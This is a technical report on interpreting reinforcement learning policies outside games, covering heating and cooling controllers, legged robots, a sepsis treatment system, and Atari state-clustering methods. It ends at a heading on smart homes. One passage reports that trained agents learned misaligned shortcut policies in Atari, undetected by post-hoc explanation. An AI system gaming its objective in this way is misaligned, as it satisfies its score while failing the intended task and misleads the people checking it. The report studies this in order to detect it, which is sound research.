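# Interpretability of reinforcement learning policies in non-game domains

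## Policies, states and why explanation began with Atari

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns measurements of the present situation into an action. Policies have controlled the heating in houses, cooling plants and the legs of walking robots, and researchers have trained others to recommend drug doses in intensive care. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A person who inspects those numbers can learn almost nothing from them about why the policy has just closed a valve, for example. Interpretability researchers look for ways to describe what a policy does and why, in terms people can use. This report covers policies that act on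 physical, clinical or technical systems. It excludes language models that learn by reinforcement to write text, which *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also covers.

### A heating controller in a real house

Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, used a learned policy to control the heating in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every 30 minutes, the policy chose an action, which consisted of a temperature for the water that the heat pump sends through the floors and a position for the valve on each floor circuit.

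The state is the full condition of the house, its equipment and the weather at that moment. The policy receives only part of the state, called the observation. Here, the observation consists of outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine, indoor temperature and humidity, and the date and hour. Heat stored deep in the floor is part of the state because it will keep warming the room for hours, but a room thermometer does not measure it directly.

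After each step the policy earns a reward. For this controller Manjavacas and colleagues use a formula that, in simplified notation, comes to

$$r_t = -\left[\, w\,a\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+D}} + (1-w)\,b\,D \,\right]$$

where $P$ is the heat pump's power use at step $t$, $D$ is the average number of degrees by which the rooms then lie outside their comfort band, $w$ is the weight on energy as against comfort (0.75 for this house), and the constants $a$ and $b$ bring the terms to a similar size. Both terms are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero. The square root makes electricity count for less when people are uncomfortable: with the rooms 3 °C out of band on average, the penalty on power halves.

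One reward by itself is a poor guide, because a warm floor pays off long after the pump has used the electricity. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

If the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0.99, a cold room a day from now would count about 62 per cent as much as a cold room in the next half-hour.

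The literature on explanation often uses two further quantities. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the controller follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ now, even if $\pi$ would have chosen a different one, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of that action. Shutting a valve at noon may have a positive advantage even if the room cools slightly, because the afternoon sun will warm it again.

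When there are only a few possible actions, a network can output a Q value for each, and the program picks the action with the largest. Water temperature can take any value in a range, and *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuous actions can't be listed this way. A common solution is to train two networks. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated heating controller that does this. Its "actor" takes in the temperatures of the room and the neighbouring room, the sunshine and several other quantities, and outputs a valve opening. Its "critic" estimates Q for that state and that opening. The actor is the policy and the critic evaluates it, and a person who wants an explanation can examine either network.

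### Kinds of explanation

During the Madrid trial, indoor temperatures often approached or passed the upper comfort limit. Manjavacas and colleagues checked the recorded actions and found the valves fully closed at those times. The controller had already stopped supplying heat, so the warmth came from spring sunshine rather than a control error. The recorded actions don't show why the policy had shut the valves. The room thermometer, the sunshine reading and the hour of the day could each have triggered the closure, and all three tend to change together on a sunny afternoon.

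One way to find out is to probe the finished network, for instance by feeding it a false sunshine reading and leaving its other inputs unchanged. This is post-hoc explanation, which is done after training on a policy that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable policy, which a person can read directly, such as a few rules ("if the room is above 22 °C, close the valve") or a short equation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes learning a readable policy directly from an approach between post-hoc explanation and intrinsic interpretability, in which researchers train a readable surrogate policy to imitate the opaque one. The surrogate explains the original only as far as the imitation is faithful.

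Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against choosing post-hoc methods on the assumption that readable models perform worse. He notes other researchers' conjecture that a well-designed readable model usually performs about as well as a closed one. He adds that a reinforcement learning system may contain several models that depend on one another, so making one of them readable can affect the whole system.

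Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one action, such as why this valve closed at three o'clock on Sunday. A global explanation describes the whole policy, including what it would do on a January night that the trial never reached. Saulières adds a middle level for sequences of actions, which would include the overheated fortnight in Madrid. A set of rules works at every level, since the reader can follow the one rule that fired or study them all. Many post-hoc methods are local, so even a correct explanation of what the policy did on the sunny Sunday may not hold in January.

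### What an Atari game gives an interpreter

Much of the early work on explaining deep policies used games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Researchers clustered the internal states of game-playing networks and drew saliency maps to highlight the pixels that most influenced a choice. The games were convenient because *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) had introduced a single interface through which a learning program could play them on an emulator. The program receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, which a person can also view, and responds with one of 18 joystick inputs. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. It can also save and restore a moment of play, so a researcher can return to the same instant and try a different move.

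The emulator also exposes all 128 bytes of the console's working memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated game code to find which bytes hold the position of the ball, the ghosts or the player, and labelled 308 such variables across 22 games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, turned the memory into a running list of the objects on screen, with each one's category, position, size and colour. They decoded it by correlating bytes with visible objects and by changing bytes one at a time to see what moved. A researcher who suspects that part of a network tracks the ball in *Pong* can compare its output with the ball's actual coordinates.

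Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still describe Atari as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They rewrote more than 45 of the games to provide object positions directly and to let researchers move the ladders in *Kangaroo* or change its scoring with a few lines of code. On the 15 games they timed, one graphics processor runs at least a million steps a second.

Atari policies are still not simple to explain. OCAtari cites work in which networks learned misaligned policies even in *Pong*, and post-hoc explanation techniques failed to detect the fault. JAXtari reports that high scores often rest on shortcuts, and that trained agents can fail when someone makes the game easier. But the platform made these discoveries possible. An Atari game's program stores the coordinates of its objects, so a researcher can test an explanation of a policy and find it wrong,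 whereas the house in Madrid has no underlying program to check against.

### A robot, a cooling plant and a hospital ward

How much of this carries over depends on the domain. Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026), in *ViSiR-Parkour*, trained a four-legged robot to climb and jump over rough ground. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran buildings' chillers (the machines that cool their water) and cut energy use by about 9 per cent at a university and 13 per cent at a complex of shops and flats. The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London, recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its designers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations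 on prescription decision making*.

| | Atari game | Walking robot | Cooling plant | Intensive-care ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | A screen people can read | 42 body measurements, a speed command, two depth images | 50 sensor values | A patient's condition, sorted into one of 750 clusters |
| Actions | 18 joystick inputs | 12 continuous joint targets | 12 settings, some continuous, some on/off | Doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure |
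| Check on the true state | Console memory | In simulation only | None; sensors drift | None beyond the record |
| Rules | Written in the game code | Approximate physics | Physics, plus 83 constraints | Still in dispute among doctors |
| Repeat runs | Thousands of frames a second | Cheap in simulation, costly on the machine | About 300 samples a day | Past records only |

The robot's 42 numbers are proprioception, its measurements of its own body: three for how fast it is turning, three for the direction of gravity, twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds and the twelve numbers of its previous action. An engineer can name every one of them but can't tell at a glance that the robot is about to trip, whereas anyone looking at a *Pong* screen can see that the ball is about to get past the paddle. The AI Clinician is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that it assigns each patient,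 for every four-hour block, to a cluster whose number is not a diagnosis.

Actions also complicate explanation. The robot's policy outputs offsets from a standard pose, which a separate low-level controller converts into motor torques. In the cooling plants, a building management system could change the policy's choice for safety before it reached the equipment. In both cases, explaining what the policy chose does not fully explain what the machine did. The hospital ward's actions are the most similar to Atari's. An earlier sepsis system, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, divided each of the two doses into five bands, giving 25 possible actions.

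A simulator can provide the complete true state of a simulated robot. Wang and colleagues first train a teacher policy on this privileged information, then a student policy that has only cameras and body sensors. But real contact between foot and ground never quite matches the simulation. The plant had no accurate simulator. Its temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them, and Luo and colleagues found that their policy had learned to correct for some of the error. An explanation that treated the readings as accurate would have misdescribed the policy.

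The rules are also harder to specify. Facility managers could immediately tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but they could not list the constraints beforehand. It took many discussions to identify 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Doctors have not settled the right balance between fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, so the AI Clinician's reasons cannot be checked against an agreed answer.

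Outside games, the difficulty of repeating a trial under the same conditions may matter most. Luo and colleagues compared their policy with the old controller by switching between the two on alternate days for three months at each site, and they still had to correct for weather and demand. In the earlier sepsis system, the only reward came at the end of a patient's record and depended on survival, and nobody can return a patient to an earlier state to try a different dose.

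### Who needs the explanation

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine obstacles between research results and working systems. Missing simulators, fixed logs and hidden variables are prominent among them, and the seventh is that operators want explainable policies and actions. They argue that the people who own and run real systems need reassurance about a controller's aims and, after a failure, need to trace its origin. Understanding matters most when a policy works in an unexpected way, because the owners have to agree to it. For example, the cooling policy sometimes used more power on the cooling towers so that the chillers could run more efficiently, which would look like waste on the towers' meter alone.

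This judgement about what operators need is not based on a survey of them, but it fits what people report from deployments. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed air, treats opacity and lack of trust as problems to solve before such controllers are widely adopted. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues offer formulas for measuring safety or data efficiency, but for explainability they can only suggest asking people to judge.

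Engineers need explanations to find faults. Luo and colleagues discovered that the network meant to predict the effects of actions often ignored the actions. The old controller had seldom varied its settings, so the network could predict well from the state alone, and its ordinary error score looked good. A policy that chooses actions by comparing their predicted effects is useless with such a network.

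Regulators and safety assessors need something they can audit. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, as one framework a deployed policy may have to satisfy. Clinicians have a more immediate problem, because they must accept or reject a dose for a particular patient. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses the AI Clinician as its test case for accountability and safety. It puts hospital mortality in septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, at over 40 per cent.

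According to Vouros, operators have to know when to trust the system and when to take over, and detailed calculations do not help them decide. Partly for this reason, Luo and colleagues had the network predict energy use over a fixed period ahead, which facility managers found easier to grasp than discounting. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of factory systems, describes a similar problem with feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Data scientists can interpret these scores, but workers on the factory floor can rarely act on them. The survey's example is a fatigue monitor, not a reinforcement learning policy. Its attributions pointed to maximum heart rate and the angular velocity of a chest sensor, so a supervisor who read them still would not know whom to send on a break.

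## Why readable features are hard to define outside games

A feature with a plain name, such as the fatigue monitor's "maximum heart rate", can still be useless to the person who needs the explanation. It helps to decide what counts as an interpretable feature, and for which reader, before asking which inputs a policy relies on.

### What makes a feature interpretable

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model is only as interpretable as its features. It draws on work with experts in five fields, including child welfare, cardiac surgery and satellite monitoring. The child-welfare screeners received a risk score from 1 to 20, which a linear model computed from more than 400 features. The screeners were confused, mostly by the features, even though linear models are among the easiest models to read and people had chosen and worded the features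 by hand. One expert could not see why having two parents with missing dates of birth should lower a child's risk.

The research literature gives little help in defining readable features. Zytek and colleagues found 106 papers in leading journals and conferences that mention interpretable features. Only 30 included even a brief definition, and one measured interpretability by testing users.

An interpretable feature can be defined as a state feature that the intended user can understand and reason with. Zytek and colleagues break interpretability into separate properties. The table gives examples of these properties in control problems.

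| Property | What it requires | Example from control |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the user knows | "Left knee angle", not "x17" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing the user would choose | "The pump is off", not "pump on: false" |
| Understandable | A real quantity the user can reason about | Humidity, not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | A reason to think it matters to the result | Sunshine, for a heating controller |
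| Abstract concept | An expert's combination of simpler measurements | "Secure footing" |
| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | An average pulse shown with the pulse trace |
| Simulatable | Enough detail for the user to recompute it | Foot height, with its formula |

Few features need all seven. The list was also made for models that predict one outcome, such as a surgical complication. A policy chooses actions, so in control a meaningful feature is one that the user expects to affect which action is chosen or its consequences.

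Features that suit a model must instead help it predict or act, and must be in a format it accepts. Developers usually also rescale them so that training goes smoothly. Zytek and colleagues call the resulting features "model-ready", and they can be very hard to read. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Each reading of the robot's body consists of 16 numbers. Eight of these encode the orientations of the hand and the base as quaternions, which are convenient for calculation, but no single number in them is a tilt in degrees. One version of the policy sorts each of the 16 numbers into one of 256 bins and passes the results to the network as roughly 66 fragments of text.

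An operator would rather hear that the hand is tilted 20 degrees to the left. Zytek and colleagues therefore want developers to also write conversions into readable terms like these. The conversions might undo the rescaling, group values at boundaries that matter to people, or flag a reading that software filled in because the sensor sent nothing. The satellite operators had specifically asked for such flags.

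Whether it is worth converting a network's raw inputs into readable features depends on the reader. A developer debugging the network may want the exact numbers it receives. Someone who makes decisions with the system usually wants an explanation in terms of real objects and events. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, warn that explanations made for debugging may mean nothing to non-experts. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. One good answer is that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, which wheel speeds and map coordinates would not reveal.

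### Five difficulties, starting with a leg

**The useful quantity may depend on several inputs at once.** Take a robot leg that moves in a vertical plane, with its hip 0.5 m above flat ground and two links of 0.3 m each. The hip angle measures how far the upper link has swung from vertical, and the knee angle measures the bend between the links. The height of the foot is

$$h = 0.5 - 0.3\cos(\text{hip}) - 0.3\cos(\text{hip}+\text{knee})$$

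With the knee at −67 degrees and the hip at 30 degrees, the two cosine terms are 0.26 m and 0.24 m, and the foot is on the ground. If the hip moves to 0 degrees and the knee stays at −67, the terms become 0.30 m and 0.12 m, and the foot is about 8 cm in the air. The knee angle alone therefore doesn't determine whether the foot is on the ground. Neither does the hip angle, because with the hip still at 0 degrees, a knee angle of −48 degrees would put the foot back on the ground.

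Examining the joints one at a time can mislead in another way. In the standing pose, moving the knee by one degree shifts the foot by about 3 mm, while moving the hip by one degree shifts it by only half a millimetre. An engineer who moved each joint slightly would conclude that the hip hardly matters, even though returning the hip to an angle of 0 lifts the foot off the ground.

**Inputs move together.** When a robot walks steadily on a flat floor, its hip and knee repeat the same motion at every stride. In a recording of that walk, the knee angle alone might predict contact with the ground almost perfectly, but the prediction would fail on stairs. We therefore can't tell from the recording whether the policy responds to the knee, the hip or the height of the foot. The same overlap complicates Shapley values, which divide the credit for an action among its inputs. Descriptions of whole behaviours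 also overlap. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) give the example of moving forward fast and moving forward slowly in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. A unit in the network that tracks one will appear to track the other, so they subtract the shared part before scoring how cleanly a unit matches a behaviour.

**The meaning of a reading can depend on the readings before it.** A foot 8 cm off the ground may be rising at the start of a step or coming down at the end, and the joint angles can be the same in both cases. To test how much changes over time matter to a policy, Zhao and colleagues gave one version of their model the last eight readings of the robot's body and another version eight copies of the current reading, so that both had the same number of inputs. On 20 simulated two- or three-stage kitchen tasks, the version with the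 real history succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time and the version with copies 30.8 per cent, so the changes in the readings carried useful information. Longer histories, of up to 96 readings, eventually made control worse.

The same reading can also mean different things depending on where a run starts. *When Absolute State Fails* (Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that slides along two rails to pick up fallen bottles at the back of shop shelves. A given rail position may be right in front of the bottle in one run and a few centimetres off in the next. A policy trained on absolute rail positions completed 2.5 per cent of its attempts, while one trained on positions relative to the start of each run completed 37.5 per cent. Alvarez and colleagues also changed how the policy expressed its movements, so the change in input accounts for only part of the improvement. These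 policies and those of Zhao and colleagues learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning would receive the same kinds of measurement.

**The relevant part of the state may be hidden.** A foot at height zero may be carrying the robot's weight or just brushing the floor. Joint angles can be the same in both cases, so no feature calculated from them alone can distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues' 16 numbers can't distinguish them either, since they include no force or touch. A program may be able to estimate the load from a history of readings, for example from how the body sinks after a step, but an explanation should then present the load as an estimate.

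Nobody knows in advance which behaviours to name. Researchers who study image networks can search for listed properties such as colour, shape and viewing angle. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that robot learning has no such list, because the strategies emerge during training. One unit might follow the rhythm of a gait and another might respond to slipping. A search based on a hand-written list can find both "foot down" and "body level" and still miss a strategy that nobody had named. Wang, Xiao and colleagues instead use decision trees to extract a substitute list from the policy.

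### Features that people write

The most direct remedy is to write the missing features as code. Hayes and Shah (2017) did this in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* so that a robot could answer a co-worker's questions about its controller. A programmer writes predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the state, and pairs each with a phrase in ordinary language. For the leg, one predicate might be true when the foot is less than 1 cm from the ground, paired with the phrase "the foot is down". Another might test whether the hip has moved ahead of the foot.

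The system then observes the controller and records which predicates hold in each state and which action follows. If someone asks when the robot pushes off, the system collects the states in which it did so and searches for a short logical formula over the predicates that is true in those states and false in the others. It then replaces each predicate with its phrase, which might give the answer that the robot pushes off when the foot is down and the hip is ahead of it. To explain why the robot did not push off just now, the system can report which part of the formula is false in the current state.

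This procedure does not depend on how the controller works internally. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-coded logic, to reinforcement learning that stores its values in a table, and to deep reinforcement learning. They report that it helped non-experts diagnose faults.

The drawback is that someone has to think of every predicate. If the policy pushes off in response to a slight slip and no predicate covers slipping, the search will return either a long, awkward formula or a neat one that fits the recording only by coincidence. Someone also has to judge where to set each threshold. If any foot higher than 1 cm counts as being in the air, so does a foot resting on a 3 cm kerb.

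Predicates written for one setting may not work in another. *GRAIL* (2026) describes this problem for policies that combine logical rules with a neural network, where even "left" can mean different things in different environments, so a hand-written test for it does not carry over. The paper proposes having a large language model write the test for each environment. That saves labour, but a person still has to verify that the generated code checks for what the predicate's name describes.

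A programmer can also skip the yes-or-no step and calculate a physical quantity, such as the foot height itself. This is useful because a sceptical engineer can repeat the calculation. But the formula for the leg assumes a level body and a known hip height, and joint sensors measure neither. If the body pitches by 5 degrees while the hip stays at 0.5 m, a foot calculated to be at 8 cm is actually at about 6 cm or 11 cm, depending on the direction of the tilt. Every calculated feature relies on a model of the machine, so an error in that model causes an error in the explanation.

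Giving the policy the more readable quantity from the start may not reduce its success rate much. Zhao and colleagues trained their model with either the position and orientation of the robot's hand, which a person would find easier to picture, or the robot's joint angles. With a history of eight readings sent straight to the part of the network that generates movements, the hand version succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time and the joint version 36.2 per cent. When the readings went in alongside the images and the instruction, the hand version succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time and the joint version 35.8 per cent. These results come from single training runs in simulation.

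### Features that a network learns

Some concepts are easy to recognise but hard to program. An experienced operator may spot a robot's slipping foot at once but be unable to write a formula for it. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets users name the concepts themselves. For each concept, someone collects examples of states with and without it, and a small classifier learns to tell them apart.

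The classifiers help explain why an agent did not follow a plan that the user prefers. Suppose the user of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* asks why the character does not walk left, and the reason is a deadly skull. The program first lists every concept that is absent from the state where walking left fails, including "no skull on the left". It then tries the move in nearby states. If the move works in a state that also lacks one of these concepts, the move evidently does not require that concept, and the program removes it from the list. The program offers a remaining concept as the explanation. Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version lowers a concept's probability at each such state and removes the concept only when the probability is very small.

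If the program rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. This partly solves the problem of unnamed strategies because the user learns that a word is missing, but only for the question they asked. The program also needs a simulator or another model in which it can try the move repeatedly.

The classifiers averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy in *Montezuma's Revenge* and versions of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. In a test with 48 students, those given concept explanations solved a *Sokoban* puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those shown highlighted regions of the screen. But scripts had generated the classifiers' training examples. A script can look up whether a switch is on in *Sokoban*, but someone has to go through recordings to mark when a foot slips.

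These classifiers sit outside the policy, which may not use the concepts at all. A concept bottleneck builds them in. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

where $g$ turns the state into values for named concepts and $f$ chooses the action from those values alone. Training rewards the network for good actions and also penalises it when $g$ disagrees with people's labels. A user can then inspect the concept values, change one and see whether the action changes. Since nothing reaches $f$ except through the concepts, the policy cannot act on an input that leaves all of them unchanged.

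The obvious difficulty is labelling, because reinforcement learning may visit millions of states and the simplest training method needs concept labels for all of them. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 500 labels or fewer in three test environments and 5,000 or fewer in two Atari games, without losing performance. Their method trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. It also spreads these requests throughout training, because an unskilled policy never reaches the later situations that a skilled one must handle. A program could extract the concept values in all five environments, but for a warehouse robot someone would have to provide even the 500 labels.

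### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could take over much of the labelling. Ye and colleagues found GPT-4o effective as a labeller in some of their environments but not in others.

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a real robot arm that stores food, heats bread, serves iced cola and brews coffee. A language model proposed concepts for each task, such as "microwave door open", and people reviewed them. A vision-language model then judged whether each concept was true in each training image. A small network learned from these labels to estimate the concepts itself, so the vision-language model is not needed once the robot is running. A decision tree learned to choose the next skill from the concepts by imitating an expert.

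Wen and colleagues scored each policy by how much of a task it completed before its first wrong choice of skill. With access to the previous step, the tree scored 84.6 per cent on the bread task and 95.1 per cent on the cola task, but only 37.1 per cent on coffee. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly scored 68.0 per cent on bread, 19.6 on cola and 5.5 on coffee. The comparison favours the tree, which had learned from an expert, while the vision-language model worked from a description of the task. Without the previous step, the tree's score on bread fell to 35.7 per cent. The bread task uses the same skill more than once, so the right choice depends on what the robot has already done, which a single photograph may not show.

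The results depended heavily on the quality of the labels. When Wen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no judgements with scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, performance dropped on all four tasks and the trees grew larger and harder to follow. They also acknowledge that the yes-or-no judgements may be unreliable for subtle visual states or complicated spatial relations.

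A single misjudged concept can reverse a decision. In one example, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door. The network gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree's output was to open the door. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1, the output changed to closing the door. This shows how a bottleneck helps with debugging. It also shows that a concept's name only approximately describes what the tree tests, since most readers would take 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a weak yes.

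Error rates from other robot data suggest how often this could happen. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a concept bottleneck identified objects and conditions such as "grasped" in a set of robot manipulation recordings. Its mean accuracy was 91.9 per cent, and its accuracy was above 75 per cent for most concepts. These figures measure how well the network reproduced its labels, so any mistakes in the labels would be additional. If a decision depended on four concepts, each identified with 91.9 per cent accuracy and independent errors, all four would be right only about 71 per cent of the time. The average may also hide poor performance on rare events, because a detector that never reports a slip is 98 per cent accurate if the robot slips in 2 per cent of the images. Naming features after training is no more reliable. *Detecting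 and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives a median precision of about 0.75 for features found inside trained robot networks, so roughly a quarter of a typical concept's detections are false.

Wen and colleagues' concepts also explain only part of the behaviour. They account for the choice to close the microwave, but not for the arm's movements, which a separate controller produces. "Door open" has an ordinary name and is visible in a photograph, unlike the forces and joint movements that close the door.

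### Do engineers already understand the inputs?

A control engineer might reply that most of this trouble is unnecessary, and that policies for plants and robots should be easier to interpret than policies for Atari, because people designed the sensors to measure things they care about. A pressure has a unit, a normal range and a safe limit, whereas one pixel means nothing by itself.

Processing raw data into features can remove details that trained readers know how to use. Zytek and colleagues found that security analysts got more from raw network logs than from the features their model used, because the logs were familiar and gave them something to investigate. Clinicians often found a patient's pulse trace more useful than its average.

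Raw sensor readings can serve as readable features when there are few of them, each one matters separately, and a reading means the same thing every time. For example, a rule that closes a heating valve above 22 °C needs no translation. Raw readings are also the best place to look for some faults, such as a sensor stuck at one value. A facility manager who sees a chiller's water pressure above its limit does not need a learned concept to understand the danger.

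The argument weakens when the readings have to be combined. People combine the pixels of an image effortlessly when they look at it, but even an expert has to do trigonometry to work out from joint angles whether a foot is on the ground. The meaning of a reading can also change, even when its units are familiar. In the shop-shelf experiment, even a measurement as simple as the robot's position on a rail called for different movements in different runs when its value was the same.

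An engineer can also understand an input without knowing how much the policy depends on it. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of their model without body readings. It succeeded in 54.6 per cent of attempts on 45 simple kitchen tasks, compared with 57.7 per cent for the best version that received a current body reading. The cameras and the instruction were therefore enough for most of the performance, although a policy that receives body readings might still rely on them heavily. An engineer who explained such a robot entirely through its joint angles could easily miss the main reasons for its actions.

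## Mapping a policy's behaviour: from Atari clusters to gait phases

A researcher who doesn't know which features matter can record a policy at many moments, group the similar ones, and look for what each group has in common. Readable features label the groups, so the policy doesn't have to use them as inputs. The approach became established on Atari, where such labels were easy to extract. Researchers have since tried it on a smart home and on simulated running robots.

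### A map of 120,000 game states

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which output a Q value for each joystick input. While a trained network played, they recorded 120,000 game states and the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which are the numbers its units produce for each state. The layer had 512 units, so each game state became a point in 512-dimensional space.

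To draw these points on a flat map, Zahavy and colleagues first compressed the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then applied t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a standard method for visualising such data. It turns the distances from a point $x_i$ to all the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

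The probability is high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. The width $\sigma_i$ is adapted to each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The program moves the points to make the similarities on the map match the original ones as closely as it can.

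The result looks like a group of islands. Its axes have no meaning, so Zahavy and colleagues wrote code to extract features from the game screen and coloured the points by them. For *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the features were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel through the wall, defined as at least one clear column of bricks. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for air. The features were the submarine's position and direction, its oxygen, the number of enemies, the divers waiting and aboard, and the lives left.

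The colours showed that the *Breakout* policy had two stages. In the first, it dug a tunnel on the left of the screen. These states formed three neighbouring clusters, and play stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Play then moved to other clusters, in which the policy kept the ball above the bricks as long as possible, because the ball scores quickly there and can't be lost. Colouring the map by time showed that the policy could get stuck when only a few bricks were left, repeating the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

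The *Seaquest* map was more useful for finding faults. States with a diver aboard formed their own clusters, so the network's activations distinguished them, but its value estimates did not rise in those states. The policy never collected more than two divers, although the game gives a bonus for surfacing with six. Someone who saw only the clusters might have concluded that the network had learned that collecting divers leads to a reward.

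Zahavy and colleagues call hand-crafted features very powerful but say they require manual work. Someone also had to suspect that tunnels mattered before they could design the tunnel feature.

### From clusters to skills

The same paper presents a model meant to automate reading the map, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, with its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. The SAMDP replaces the thousands of states with about 20 clusters, and individual actions with skills. A skill is everything the policy does between entering one cluster and reaching another.

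Zahavy and colleagues describe each state by its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate. They group the states with a modified form of K-means, which normally assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. In their version, a state joins a cluster only if the states just before and after it are also close to that cluster. They then measure how often play moves from each cluster to every other, how many steps that takes and how much reward it brings.

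The program repeats this for 15 to 25 clusters and several window lengths, then picks a model that ranks well on four measures: how closely it agrees with the network's own value estimates, how compact the clusters are, how rarely the agent moves between them, and how predictable the next cluster is. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better, although random clusters are easy to beat. The automatic clusters for *Breakout* were consistent with those people had identified by hand.

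A small maze shows how much depends on the coordinates. An agent walks from the start to a ball and then back again. Its state is $(x, y, b)$, where $b$ is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. Clustering by position alone mixes the two journeys, because the routes overlap. Zahavy and colleagues changed the coordinates to

$$\phi(x,y)=\begin{cases}(x,y) & \text{if } b=0\\ (2L-x,\,y) & \text{if } b=1\end{cases}$$

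where $L$ is the width of the maze. This moves the return journey into a mirror image of the maze next to the original. In a maze 10 squares wide, a square at $x=3$ stays at 3 on the way out and becomes 17 on the way back. The clusters now matched the skills.

Whoever chose this transformation already knew that $b$ was the variable to separate. Zahavy and colleagues argue that a deep Q-network learns a suitable representation by itself, so they cluster its activations instead of screens. One *Breakout* cluster supports their argument. An emulator bug sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the network's activations at those moments formed a separate cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel.

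They also tested whether the model could predict a bad run early. They built it from 100 recorded games, estimated separate transition probabilities for the best and worst of them, and followed 60 new games. When a game's transitions began to look more like those of the worst games, the program "ejected" it, as if handing control to a human. The remaining games scored on average 36 per cent higher than the full set in *Breakout*, 20 per cent higher in *Seaquest* and 4.7 per cent higher in *Pacman*. Nobody took over the ejected games, so these figures measure how well the model predicts failure, but not whether a handover would have helped.

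### Command, location and activity in a smart home

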